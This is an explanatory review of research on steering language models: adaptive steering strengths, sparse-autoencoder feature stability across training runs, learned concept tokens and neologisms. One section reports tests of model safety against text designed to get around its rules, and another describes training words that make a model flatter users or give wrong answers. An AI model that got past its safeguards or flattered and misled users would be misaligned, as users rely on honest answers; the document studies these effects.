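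One test of this idea used prompts that break off just before the target word. For the concept of dogs, the prompt includes an instruction to mention dogs and some examples, then ends with an unfinished sentence such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Recording the activation at "my" gave the best vectors on all three models. The word "dog" appears in the examples, but at the recorded token the model still has to produce it.

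However, averaging over the instruction, question and answer together did nearly as well as using the last token of the prompt, and slightly better on Qwen, so the table doesn't support a simple rule to leave out the answer. Robertson and colleagues got better steering from activations averaged over the response than from the last prompt token. Their responses followed a prompt that named the behaviour, so attention could still carry information from the instruction to later tokens. An answer on its own lacks that context.

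A vector meant to replace a definition should be computed from text that includes the instruction. The difference-in-means vectors in AxBench came from finished answers, which may be part of why they did so badly.

### Letting the text set the strength

A fixed vector also applies the same push to inputs that need different amounts. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keep the direction fixed and compute the strength from the current activation. Their method, CLAS, changes an activation h to

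h′ = h + (c · [h, 1])·d

Here d is a steering vector of length 1, and [h, 1] is the activation with the number 1 added at the end. The sensing vector c turns [h, 1] into a single number, the strength. If every entry of c except the last is zero, the strength is constant and CLAS becomes ordinary steering.

In the three-number model used earlier for clamping, let d = (0, 1, 0) and c = (0, −1, 0, 3). At the activation (2, 1, 0), the strength is −1 + 3 = 2, so the result is (2, 3, 0). At (2, 3, 0), where the concept is already present, the strength is 0 and nothing changes. With these values, CLAS does the same thing as clamping. But clamping takes its rule from the SAE, while CLAS learns c from examples and can respond to any pattern in the activation.

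Each layer has its own direction and sensing vector. Hsu and colleagues first extract the directions from up to 200 labelled prompts. They then freeze the rest of the model and train the sensing vectors on ten prompts paired with desired completions, to make those completions more probable. The fixed-strength baseline uses the same directions but applies a single strength across all layers, chosen by a search that scores generated answers.

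On 11 tasks that the test prompts never name, CLAS raised average accuracy from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5-7B, from 73.8% to 83.6% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.4% to 88.0% on Llama-3.1-70B. Tuning took minutes instead of an hour or more on these models. The gain depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Fixed strength | CLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 42.0% | 76.0% |
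| Translating into Chinese and French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Solving coding problems in C++ | 57.0% | 62.5% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Needlessly complex vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

A tone or a style of vocabulary can apply equally to every word, so adding a steering vector at a constant strength is enough. Step-by-step arithmetic requires different things at different points in the answer, and a teaching technique such as Socratic questioning is probably closer to arithmetic in this respect. In another demonstration, one direction per layer made one field of a structured answer more positive and another more negative, which no constant strength could do.

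Adapting to context does not explain the whole gain. On Llama-3.1-8B the sensing vectors contain about 131,000 trained numbers, while the baseline has one tuned number. In the paper's control experiments, which replaced the meaningful directions with random ones, CLAS still reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, more than the meaningful directions achieved at a fixed strength. On Llama-3.1-8B it reached 63.1%, compared with 24.7% for random directions at a fixed strength. Meaningful directions added another 14 to 20 points on these two models, so they matter, but the sensing vectors must also contain some of the concept.

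A CLAS stand-in is therefore less compact than a single vector, and its success is weaker evidence that the direction represents what its label suggests. DSAS, an earlier adaptive method, uses a probe at each layer to decide when to steer, but overall it did no better than steering at a fixed strength. Other researchers train steering strengths that vary by token to reproduce the effect of a prompt.

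### The claim that steering is more robust than prompting

Most of these results make steering look less dependable than a written instruction. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*. Their method, Steering Target Atoms (STA), compares SAE feature activations on answers with and without the desired behaviour. It keeps the features that are both sufficiently stronger and sufficiently more often active on the desired answers. The SAE's decoder then converts these features into one steering vector.

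The main tests concern safety. One measures how often a model answers safely when the user's message contains text designed to get around its rules. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B-it, along with accuracy on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Method | Safe answers | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 70.4% | 72.1% | 75.7% |
| Handwritten prompt | 78.7% | 71.1% | 74.8% |
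| Generated prompt | 75.6% | 70.8% | 75.7% |
| Difference in means | 91.5% | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| STA | 95.8% | 70.3% | 71.7% |

Both vectors clearly beat both prompts. The plain difference in means accounted for most of the advantage. STA improved on it further but lost 3.5 points on GSM8K.

Two prompts are a small sample, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test every possible prompt, so they converted prompts into vectors. They recorded the activation at a space placed after the prompt, subtracted the activation at a space without the prompt, and steered with the difference. The converted prompts worked significantly better than the originals. This is the most convincing part of the case, because each vector comes from the same words as the prompt it is compared with. Averaging activations over the whole prompt instead badly damaged the model's general abilities, which fits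 the finding by Ye and colleagues that the last token is a better source than an average when the text contains no answer.

"Robust" has a narrower meaning here than in the studies of individual questions. In these attacks, the user's text competes with the instruction, and RePS vectors had also beaten prompts when users told the model to ignore its rules. But on ordinary requests, with the same model and layer, AxBench found that prompts did far better than a difference-in-means vector.

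The behaviour also suits a fixed vector because Gemma already answers safely most of the time. The vector only has to strengthen an existing tendency, and it can push in much the same direction on every question. A teaching technique, by contrast, requires different behaviour at each step of a lesson. A fair test for that kind of behaviour would convert the definition into a vector in the same way and count the ordinary questions on which the vector makes the answer worse. Unlike the plain difference in means, STA also depends on the particular SAE training run that produced its features.

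## Retraining the autoencoder: which features come back

An SAE starts training from random weights, and two runs with different starting weights can produce different dictionaries. A feature that appears in both runs probably reflects something in the language model or its text, but one that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run, and its label may not fit any feature in the next dictionary.

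To test which features come back, researchers retrain the autoencoder on the same language model and the same text in the same order, changing only the random initialization. The features come in no particular order, so feature 500 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in the other. Researchers therefore calculate the cosine similarity between every decoder direction from one run and every decoder direction from the other. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Finally, researchers count the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7.

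### How much two runs have in common

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict version of this test. They matched features by both encoder and decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same feature in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia-160M, a small open model, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42% of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, they shared 30%.

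Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share seemed to level off above zero, so some features might never have a counterpart, however many SAEs are trained.

Many of the unmatched features had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a judge model that saw only this description was right 86.5% of the time about which texts activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of just 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. So a clear label doesn't show that a second run would find the same feature.

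Overlap between runs depended heavily on the training settings. It rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries or when more features could be active at once. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain an unusual concept, but that concept is less likely to reappear after retraining. TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features on each token, overlapped less than SAEs trained with an older penalty on the size of the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the differences between runs to the training loss, which has many local optima where a run can settle.

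The popular Gemma Scope SAEs, used in AxBench, can't show which features come back under a new random seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed, so agreement between them may partly reflect their common start.

An SAE can also reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, training on 5 million tokens brought reconstruction fairly close to the reference, but only 2% of the features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. They also prove that more data will bring two runs to the same dictionary only under certain conditions, including that a single best dictionary exists and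 that training approaches it.

### The same space with different axes

A low count of matching features can hide a close agreement between two dictionaries. Suppose that one SAE has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space:

e₁ = (1, 0, 0), e₂ = (0, 1, 0), e₃ = (0, 0, 1)

A second SAE has these three instead:

a = (2, −1, 2)/3, b = (2, 2, −1)/3, c = (−1, 2, 2)/3

Each of these also has length 1, and they are at right angles to one another. The cosine between an axis and one of the new directions is just one of the new direction's coordinates, so the highest cosine available is 2/3, or 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm can give all three axes a partner at 0.67, but every pair falls below 0.7 and the test counts every feature as lost. Yet the two sets span exactly the same space, and one can rebuild any old direction from the new ones:

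e₁ = (2a + 2b − c)/3

Steering with a, b and c at strengths 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 therefore has exactly the same effect as steering with e₁ at strength 1.

However, one dictionary can suit some purposes better than the other. If texts often contain the first concept alone, the sparsity requirement would favour the first dictionary, because the first SAE needs one active feature to describe that concept and the second needs several. The second SAE also can't represent e₁ exactly, because an SAE's activations are never negative. The choice is ambiguous when the text does little to favour one set of axes over the other.

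Using the best match as a replacement would also be a mistake, because adding the vector a instead of e₁ gives two-thirds of the intended push, an equal push along e₃ and a smaller one against e₂. In general, a replacement of length 1 whose cosine with the original is r has an unwanted component of length √(1 − r²). At the threshold of 0.7, that component is 0.71, slightly larger than the useful part, so two features can pass the test and still steer quite differently.

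### What stable and unstable features do

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They call a feature stable if that share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. In the main setup, about 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

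This is better agreement than Paulo and Belrose found, but the test ignores encoder directions and uses a different model, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen features, either stable or unstable, from the SAE's reconstruction, put the result back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Unstable features are active less than half as often as stable ones, so the team removed four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Even then, removing stable features did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the predictions.

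Unstable features also tended to respond to parts of words, with typical labels such as "the substring 'Tro' at the start of words" and words ending in "-el". Stable features more often responded to phrases such as "so as to" and "no longer", or to groups of related words. Among features with reasonably accurate labels, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88% accuracy.

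This is fairly encouraging for handles, since a vector for words that start with "Tro" would rarely be useful. But the study measured what features contribute when the model runs normally and did not steer with them, so it doesn't show that stable features make better steering vectors.

As a group, the unstable features occupied closely matching parts of the activation space from one run to the next, so they were not simply noise. They also occupied a smaller part of the space than the stable features did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in an artificial dataset with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time. They also found the plane again, but covered it with different directions in each run, so a feature in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The circle for days of the week may have the same problem, because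 many sets of directions can cover a circle.

The evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example. The shared region in GPT-2 has an effective size of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, far more than the two dimensions of a plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that other causes may account for some unstable features.

Stability helps show whether SAE features reflect something the model learned, which label scores don't reliably show. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, stable features largely disappeared, but some labels still scored well. Heap (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, likewise warns that high label scores don't guarantee that an SAE has recovered features the model uses.

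More training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older kind of SAE had almost no unstable features but reconstructed activations less accurately. A third approach was to pool the features of several SAEs, keep those that reappeared most often and briefly train a new SAE that started from them. This improved stability with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy, but it required training several SAEs to get one.

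### Predicting stability from a single run

Most people who use a public SAE can't afford to retrain it. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) asked whether one run is enough to predict which features would return. They trained three TopK SAEs at each of three values of k on Pythia-70m, using a billion tokens, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs. They then trained a simple classifier on six statistics, including how often a feature is active, how strongly, and how much it contributes to reconstruction.

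| Active features per token (k) | Features in regular use | Stable features | AUROC, six statistics | AUROC, frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 97.3% | 64.2% | 0.868 | 0.606 |
| 128 | 89.4% | 55.7% | 0.863 | 0.678 |
| 256 | 21.4% | 3.4% | 0.708 | 0.599 |

AUROC, which AxBench also uses to score detection, is here the probability that a stable feature scores higher than an unstable one. At k = 64, AUROC averaged 0.869 over the three runs. At k = 256, about 69% of the features never became active, but that explains only part of the collapse, since just about 16% of the remaining features were stable.

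The best single predictor of whether a feature came back was crowding, the average cosine between its decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions came back more often. Lim and colleagues had expected isolated features to be the stable ones, reasoning that every run would have to find them.

Stable features matched their real counterparts, even though a crowded region may offer more directions that could pass the threshold by luck. The team compared the tokens on which matched features were active. Their activations had a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. This is consistent with the account of shared subspaces, which is about the features that have no counterpart.

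The classifier also worked on a larger Pythia model, scoring 0.846 against 0.852 for one trained on that model's own results. On GPT-2, after an adjustment for the different scale of the statistics, it scored 0.772 against 0.823. These scores may overstate how well the classifier predicts a typical feature, because the team excluded features that matched in only one of the other two runs, which are presumably the hardest to predict. All the runs also processed the text in the same order. The method has not been tested on other types of SAE, such as those in Gemma Scope, although crowding is easy to compute from any decoder.

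### A penalty on the weights

If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, an extra constraint during training might narrow the choice. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights:

λ_w · (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

In the language-model experiments, every decoder direction has length 1, so the second term is constant and the penalty affects only the encoder. On Pythia-70m, the penalty raised the share of features that strictly matched across three runs from under 2% to about 35%, counting only features that survived training.

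In the setting used for steering, the penalty reduced the dictionary from 16,384 working features to 1,699. The number of matching features therefore rose only from at most about 330 to roughly 600, a much smaller improvement than the increase in the percentage that match. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size, but they did not compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary one of that size. Losing 90% of the dictionary would also be a serious drawback for someone looking for a rare concept.

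They then steered with 300 surviving features from each SAE on three prompts. GPT-5.1 compared the steered and unsteered answers, and a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for the expected concept counted as a success. The success rate rose from 6.3% (57 of 900 answers) to 13.0% (72 of 555) with the penalised SAE. The second total is smaller because 115 of the penalised SAE's 300 features had no valid label, so their answers could not be rated for an expected concept. A user who picked features at random would also get some of these features. If they count as failures, the rate is 8.0% (72 of 900), and the difference from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

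The penalty made a label's accuracy a slightly better predictor of steering success, but the correlation only rose from 0.060 to 0.144, which is still weak. All features were steered at the same strength, so some that failed may have needed a different one.

The starting figure of under 2% is also surprisingly low, since Lim and colleagues found 64% on the same layer of the same model. The stricter matching rule can't explain the whole gap, because even when features were matched on decoder directions alone, fewer than 10% of those in the SAEs without the penalty had a close match. Dictionary size and other training choices also differed. Seed stability evidently depends on the whole training recipe, so a figure from one study is a poor guide to an SAE trained another way.

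### What happens to a saved direction

Retraining an SAE leaves the language model unchanged, and steering with a decoder direction doesn't use the rest of the dictionary, so anyone who has saved the direction, the layer and the strength can keep steering as before. Only the feature's number and label become obsolete, because they refer to the old dictionary.

Clamping also requires the feature's current activation. For most types of SAE, saving that feature's encoder weights and threshold is enough to compute it. In a TopK SAE, a feature is active only if it is among the k strongest, so one needs the whole encoder.

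If tests show that a vector produces its concept, that result holds even if the feature rarely reappears when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed. However, low seed stability weakens the claim that the vector is *the* model's representation of the concept.

### No single correct dictionary

That claim looks doubtful even for stable features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines canonical units as a set of features that is unique, complete and atomic (no feature divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If an added feature improves the reconstruction of activations, the smaller SAE lacked something that the feature supplies.

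In one comparison on GPT-2, 657 of the 1,536 features in a larger SAE had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 features. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". On texts that activated it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE had therefore missed some information entirely.

Larger dictionaries have the opposite weakness, because their features often combine simpler ones. In an example from Leask and colleagues, a small SAE might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with a single feature. The sparsity penalty rewards this, as it rewards absorption. But someone who wants to steer towards blue then has only "blue square", "blue circle"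 and "blue triangle" to choose from. Averaging the three would keep the blue but leave a mixture of shapes.

The team looked for such combinations in GPT-2 by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first one with 49,152 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. Given the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so they don't fully describe the features.

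Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is correct for every purpose, and recommend trying several.

### Moving to a new version of the model

Changing the language model is a more serious threat, because the layers that process the vector change too. The extreme case is retraining the model from scratch. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* examines nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random initializations. Applying one copy's SAE to another without changes gave "catastrophic" results. According to the post, the copies learn matching features, but each represents them in a differently rotated space.

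This is possible because the residual stream has no special axes. The toy directions a, b and c are a rotation of e₁, e₂ and e₃. If a retrained model represents the first concept along a, the old vector e₁ pushes two-thirds as far as intended towards that concept and equally far towards the second. The result is worse with more dimensions. Two random directions in Pythia-70m's 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so an old vector would have almost no component along the new direction.

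One can sometimes estimate the conversion, as Wu and colleagues did with a linear map between two Gemma models. But fitting a map requires data from both models, and a user who has saved only one vector won't have that data.

Fine-tuning should change a model's feature directions less than training a new model from scratch, because it starts from the existing weights and is unlikely to rotate the whole activation space. How well a direction is preserved probably depends on how much the training changes the model. The retraining studies don't test this, since each compares SAEs trained on a fixed language model.

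SAEs are often trained on a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and then applied to the chat model made from it. The SAE's training text may affect how well it transfers, as may the change in weights. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* cites earlier work that found that SAEs depend heavily on their training data. An SAE trained on web pages may have no good feature for behaviour that appears mainly in conversation, such as declining a request, even if its other features transfer perfectly.

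To check whether a particular feature has survived, one can compare the SAE's reconstruction error on the two models, see whether the feature is active on the same texts, and steer the chat model with it. The steering test matters most when the feature stands in for a definition, because a feature can still activate on its concept after steering with it has stopped producing that concept. If steering fails, a difference-in-means vector is easy to recompute from the original examples, whereas replacing a feature may require training a new SAE and searching it again. A written definition needs no conversion, although the new model may follow it differently.

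## Recasting: a written definition learned as one token

Steering vectors and SAE features change a model's activations while it writes. Another approach is to teach the model a new word that stands for a concept. Sastre and Rosá (2026), in *Concept Tokens*, add one token to a model's vocabulary, train it on written definitions of a concept, and then use it in prompts instead of the concept's name. Their main example is recasting, a technique for correcting language learners. If a pupil says "she like reading", the teacher might answer "She likes reading. What kind of books does she enjoy?" The teacher repeats the pupil's sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake, so the conversation continues.

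### Training a token on definitions

GPT-5 wrote eight partly redundant paragraphs defining recasting, in which the word appears 64 times. Sastre and Rosá replaced each occurrence with the new token. They then froze everything in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct except the new token's embedding e, and adjusted e to minimise the usual training loss for language models:

L(e) = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens; e)

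The sum runs over every position in a paragraph. One sentence, for example, becomes "[new token] begins with attentive listening". An embedding lowers the loss if it makes the rest of this sentence more probable, but it also has to help in the other 63 places. With a single paragraph and the token at its start, training could produce an embedding that makes the model reproduce that paragraph. Sastre and Rosá argue that using several competing definitions prevents this and favours the meaning they share.

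Training went through the paragraphs 200 times. It included no examples of a tutor talking to a pupil, and unlike HyperSteer it needed no second network. The method assumes an embedding that helps the model predict text *about* recasting will also help it recast.

### Replying to children's sentences

The test used texts that Uruguayan schoolchildren had written for a beginners' English exercise, describing a picture of a girl on a bicycle. Gemini 2.5 Pro cut the texts into short answers, left the mistakes in and wrote a question to fit each answer. After removing duplicates, Sastre and Rosá had 306 question-answer pairs, and 215 of the answers contained at least one mistake. Llama had to reply as a conversation partner and ask brief follow-up questions.

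The researchers compared five versions of the instructions. In three, they told Llama to use a technique "exclusively to correct mistakes", referring to it by the learned token, by the word "recasting", or by that word with all eight definitions before it. In the fourth, they told Llama not to use the token's technique, and the fifth did not mention correction. They sorted the replies by hand.

| Instructions | Mistake: recast | Mistake: explicit correction | No mistake: recast | No mistake: explicit correction |
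|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned token | 62.3% | 26.0% | 40.7% | 13.2% |
| Word "recasting" | 16.7% | 78.1% | 41.8% | 28.6% |
| Word and definitions | 94.0% | 5.6% | 82.4% | 7.7% |
| No mention of correction | 23.3% | 23.7% | 7.7% | 0% |
| Not the token's technique | 20.5% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 0% |

When the pupil had made a mistake, Llama recast the answer in 94% of replies with the definitions, 62% with the token trained on them, and 17% with the bare word (the concept's existing name). With the bare word, Llama mostly corrected the pupil explicitly, which recasting is meant to avoid.

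However, the definitions had side effects. When the pupil's answer was already correct, Llama still corrected it in 90% of replies with the definitions, compared with 70% with the bare word and 54% with the token. It asked a follow-up question in only 63% of all replies with the definitions, compared with 98% with the token. When one pupil correctly said the girl was 14, Llama with the definitions just repeated her age, while with the token it commented that she was young and asked whether she was in high school.

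The 90% figure makes the definitions look worse than they were, because most of these needless corrections were recasts, and recasting a correct sentence does little more than repeat it. Explicitly correcting a correct sentence is more likely to confuse a pupil, and Llama did this slightly more often with the token (12 of 91 replies) than with the definitions (7 of 91).

Llama gave 211 good replies out of 306 with the definitions and 176 with the token, counting a reply as good if it recast a mistake or left a correct sentence alone. The order could reverse if a good reply also had to include a follow-up question. With the token, at least 170 replies met both requirements. With the definitions, the number could be anywhere from 98 to 193, because the paper does not report how often a good correction came with a question.

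The definitions were also unusually long for a prompt. A teacher would probably write two or three sentences and might add that correct answers need no repetition. Sastre and Rosá did not test a short definition, which might have produced as many recasts without making Llama worse at following its other instructions.

They interpret the results for the negated token as evidence that the token works in both directions. But compared with not mentioning correction, telling Llama to avoid the technique barely reduced recasts of mistakes, from 50 to 44. It mainly reduced explicit corrections, from 51 to 17. Llama may have responded less to the token than to the surrounding words, which told it not to use a technique "to correct mistakes". The study did not test an untrained token in the same sentences, which would have shown how much the surrounding words contribute.

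### Hallucinations and a fictional tower

Sastre and Rosá trained another token on 20 paragraphs about hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in fact. They then asked Llama 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, without showing it the articles. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and its judgments closely matched human ratings on a sample of 100.

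| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Do not generate [token] | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Do not generate hallucinations | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, after the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |
| Generate [token] | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |

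Telling Llama not to generate the token reduced hallucinations, but it reduced correct answers by about as much. Llama attempted fewer questions and was no more accurate on those it attempted. Using the bare word instead had much the same effect, so the token offered no advantage here. However, telling Llama to generate the token lowered its accuracy on attempted questions, which suggests that the token captured something of the concept.

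The overall results for the token and the definitions are almost identical, but the two often led to different outcomes on the same question. Sastre and Rosá measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was only 0.35. With these totals, two unrelated methods would agree on about 45% of questions by chance, so a kappa of 0.35 means the token and the definitions gave the same result on about 64%. On the other 360 or so of the 1,000 questions, replacing the definitions with the token changed whether Llama was right, was wrong or declined to answer. Rewording the definitions might have changed just as many answers, so the low kappa doesn't prove that the token has a different meaning. But similar averages don't show that a handle has the same effect as the definition on a particular question.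 Tan and colleagues found the same problem when they looked at steering vectors question by question.

In their last experiment, Sastre and Rosá tested what a token can store. They trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article by Claude 4 Sonnet about the Austral Tower, a fictional landmark in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, Llama answered factual questions correctly and wrote accurate summaries. With the Austral Tower token, it described a large, famous tower in Montevideo but made up the builder, height and construction date. When completing a sentence with the tower's city, it wrote "New York", and it gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo.

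Sastre and Rosá conclude that a concept token can call up what a model already knows but is unreliable for storing new facts. One embedding can store a whole passage word for word if trained to, so lack of room alone doesn't explain this. The tower tokens also got only three rounds of training, compared with at least 200 for the other concepts, so longer training might have preserved more facts. Still, the result suggests that tokens suit some definitions better than others. Llama can already recast once it understands the request, but a definition full of new details, such as a shop's refund rules, would probably lose some of them.

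All of these experiments used one small model, quantized (stored at reduced precision) to four bits per weight. Apart from the Eiffel Tower article, the training texts were synthetic. The researchers chose the training settings by looking at about ten trial prompts per experiment and did not report whether a second token trained on the same definitions would behave like the first.

### Words learned from example answers

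In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) of Google DeepMind had already proposed teaching models new words. They assume that people and models divide the world into different concepts, and argue that both need new words for these concepts. A word is short and combines with other words, as "house" does in "houseboat". A new word also doesn't imply more understanding than people have. If researchers call part of a model its "sentiment" neuron, readers may assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, but an invented name doesn't suggest such a match. The misleading feature labels in earlier sections illustrate this problem with familiar words.

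Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing language may already be able to describe any concept, but argue that a description can be too long for regular use. A learned word is therefore mainly a convenience for someone who has already written a definition, and it is only worth having if it works about as well as the definition.

In an early demonstration, they trained a word to make a model's answers more varied. When repeatedly asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original Gemma model chose 5 or 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses much more varied.

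Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B-IT. Unlike Sastre and Rosá, they trained each new word on example answers. They added "Give me a [new word] answer" to each of 700 varied questions. They paired each question with an ordinary answer y⁻ and a desired answer y⁺, which a stronger model wrote to show a behaviour such as flattery.

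The training loss compares the probability p of each answer with its probability p₀ under the model before training. For an answer y to a question x, let

gain(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

The loss is then

L = −log σ(β·[gain(y⁺) − gain(y⁻)]) − log σ(β·gain(y⁺))

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), and β controls how strongly the loss responds to a gain. The first term rewards preferring the desired answer over the ordinary one, and the second rewards making the desired answer more probable.

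The second term is necessary because a preference can grow while both answers become less probable. Before training, both gains are zero and the loss is 1.39. Suppose that β is 0.2 and that training changes the gains to −5 for the desired answer and −20 for the ordinary one. The preference is now strong, but the loss is still 1.36. If the gains are 5 and −10, the preference is equally strong and the loss falls to 0.36. (The formula follows the version in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, who also used a β of 0.2. The original paper prints a plus sign where the standard loss has a minus.)

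Hewitt and colleagues measured how much of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training answers each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (training score − ordinary score)

The learned words closed an average of 92% of the gap across seven behaviours. The word for single-sentence answers closed 98%, and the words for flattery and for wrong answers each closed 103%. Only the word for long answers did poorly, at 36%. Training only on the desired answers, without the ordinary ones, gave an average of 70%. For five of the behaviours, the team put ten examples in Gemma's prompt instead of using a learned word, which closed only 46% of the gap on average.

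Learned words compare less favourably with written instructions. On five AxBench concepts, Gemma's answers with a learned word scored about 1.79 out of 2 on average, compared with about 1.82 for the prompted answers used as training data. Park and colleagues trained two words on Mistral 7B. Their word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, compared with 94.8% for the instruction that produced the training data. But their word for child-friendly answers closed only 69.2%, compared with 85.7% for the instruction. So a learned word can match a short instruction on simple behaviours but may fall behind on a quality such as writing for children, and none of these comparisons used a long definition as the instruction.

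Later work covers harder concepts. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) train new words for whole skills, again without changing the model's other weights.

### Asking the model what its word means

People can't read the meaning of a learned embedding from its numbers, but because it works like a word, they can prompt the model to describe it. Hewitt and colleagues prompted Gemma for synonyms of the learned word for single-sentence answers. The output described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" as a synonym.

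Although this looked like a failure, "lack" shortened answers when the researchers followed ordinary questions with "Give me a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the learned word, fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

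They turned this check into a general test, which they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the learned word with the model's description of it and measure whether the description has the same effect. To get longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the replies as an instruction. The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

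| Behaviour | Learned word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the learned words on average, but a description can score well without being accurate. The description for wrong answers told Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters. That produces wrong answers, and it scored higher than the learned word, but the training answers were factually wrong or flawed replies to the question. Plug-in evaluation checks one effect of a word, and very different instructions can have the same effect.

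Gemini may also have contributed to the long descriptions. Gemma sometimes showed the behaviour while answering questions about it, so Gemini could have described the behaviour in the replies. For the word that made Gemma say "like" constantly, Gemini's summary included an instruction to use fillers such as "like" and "you know?", which Hewitt and colleagues suspect came from the style of Gemma's answers.

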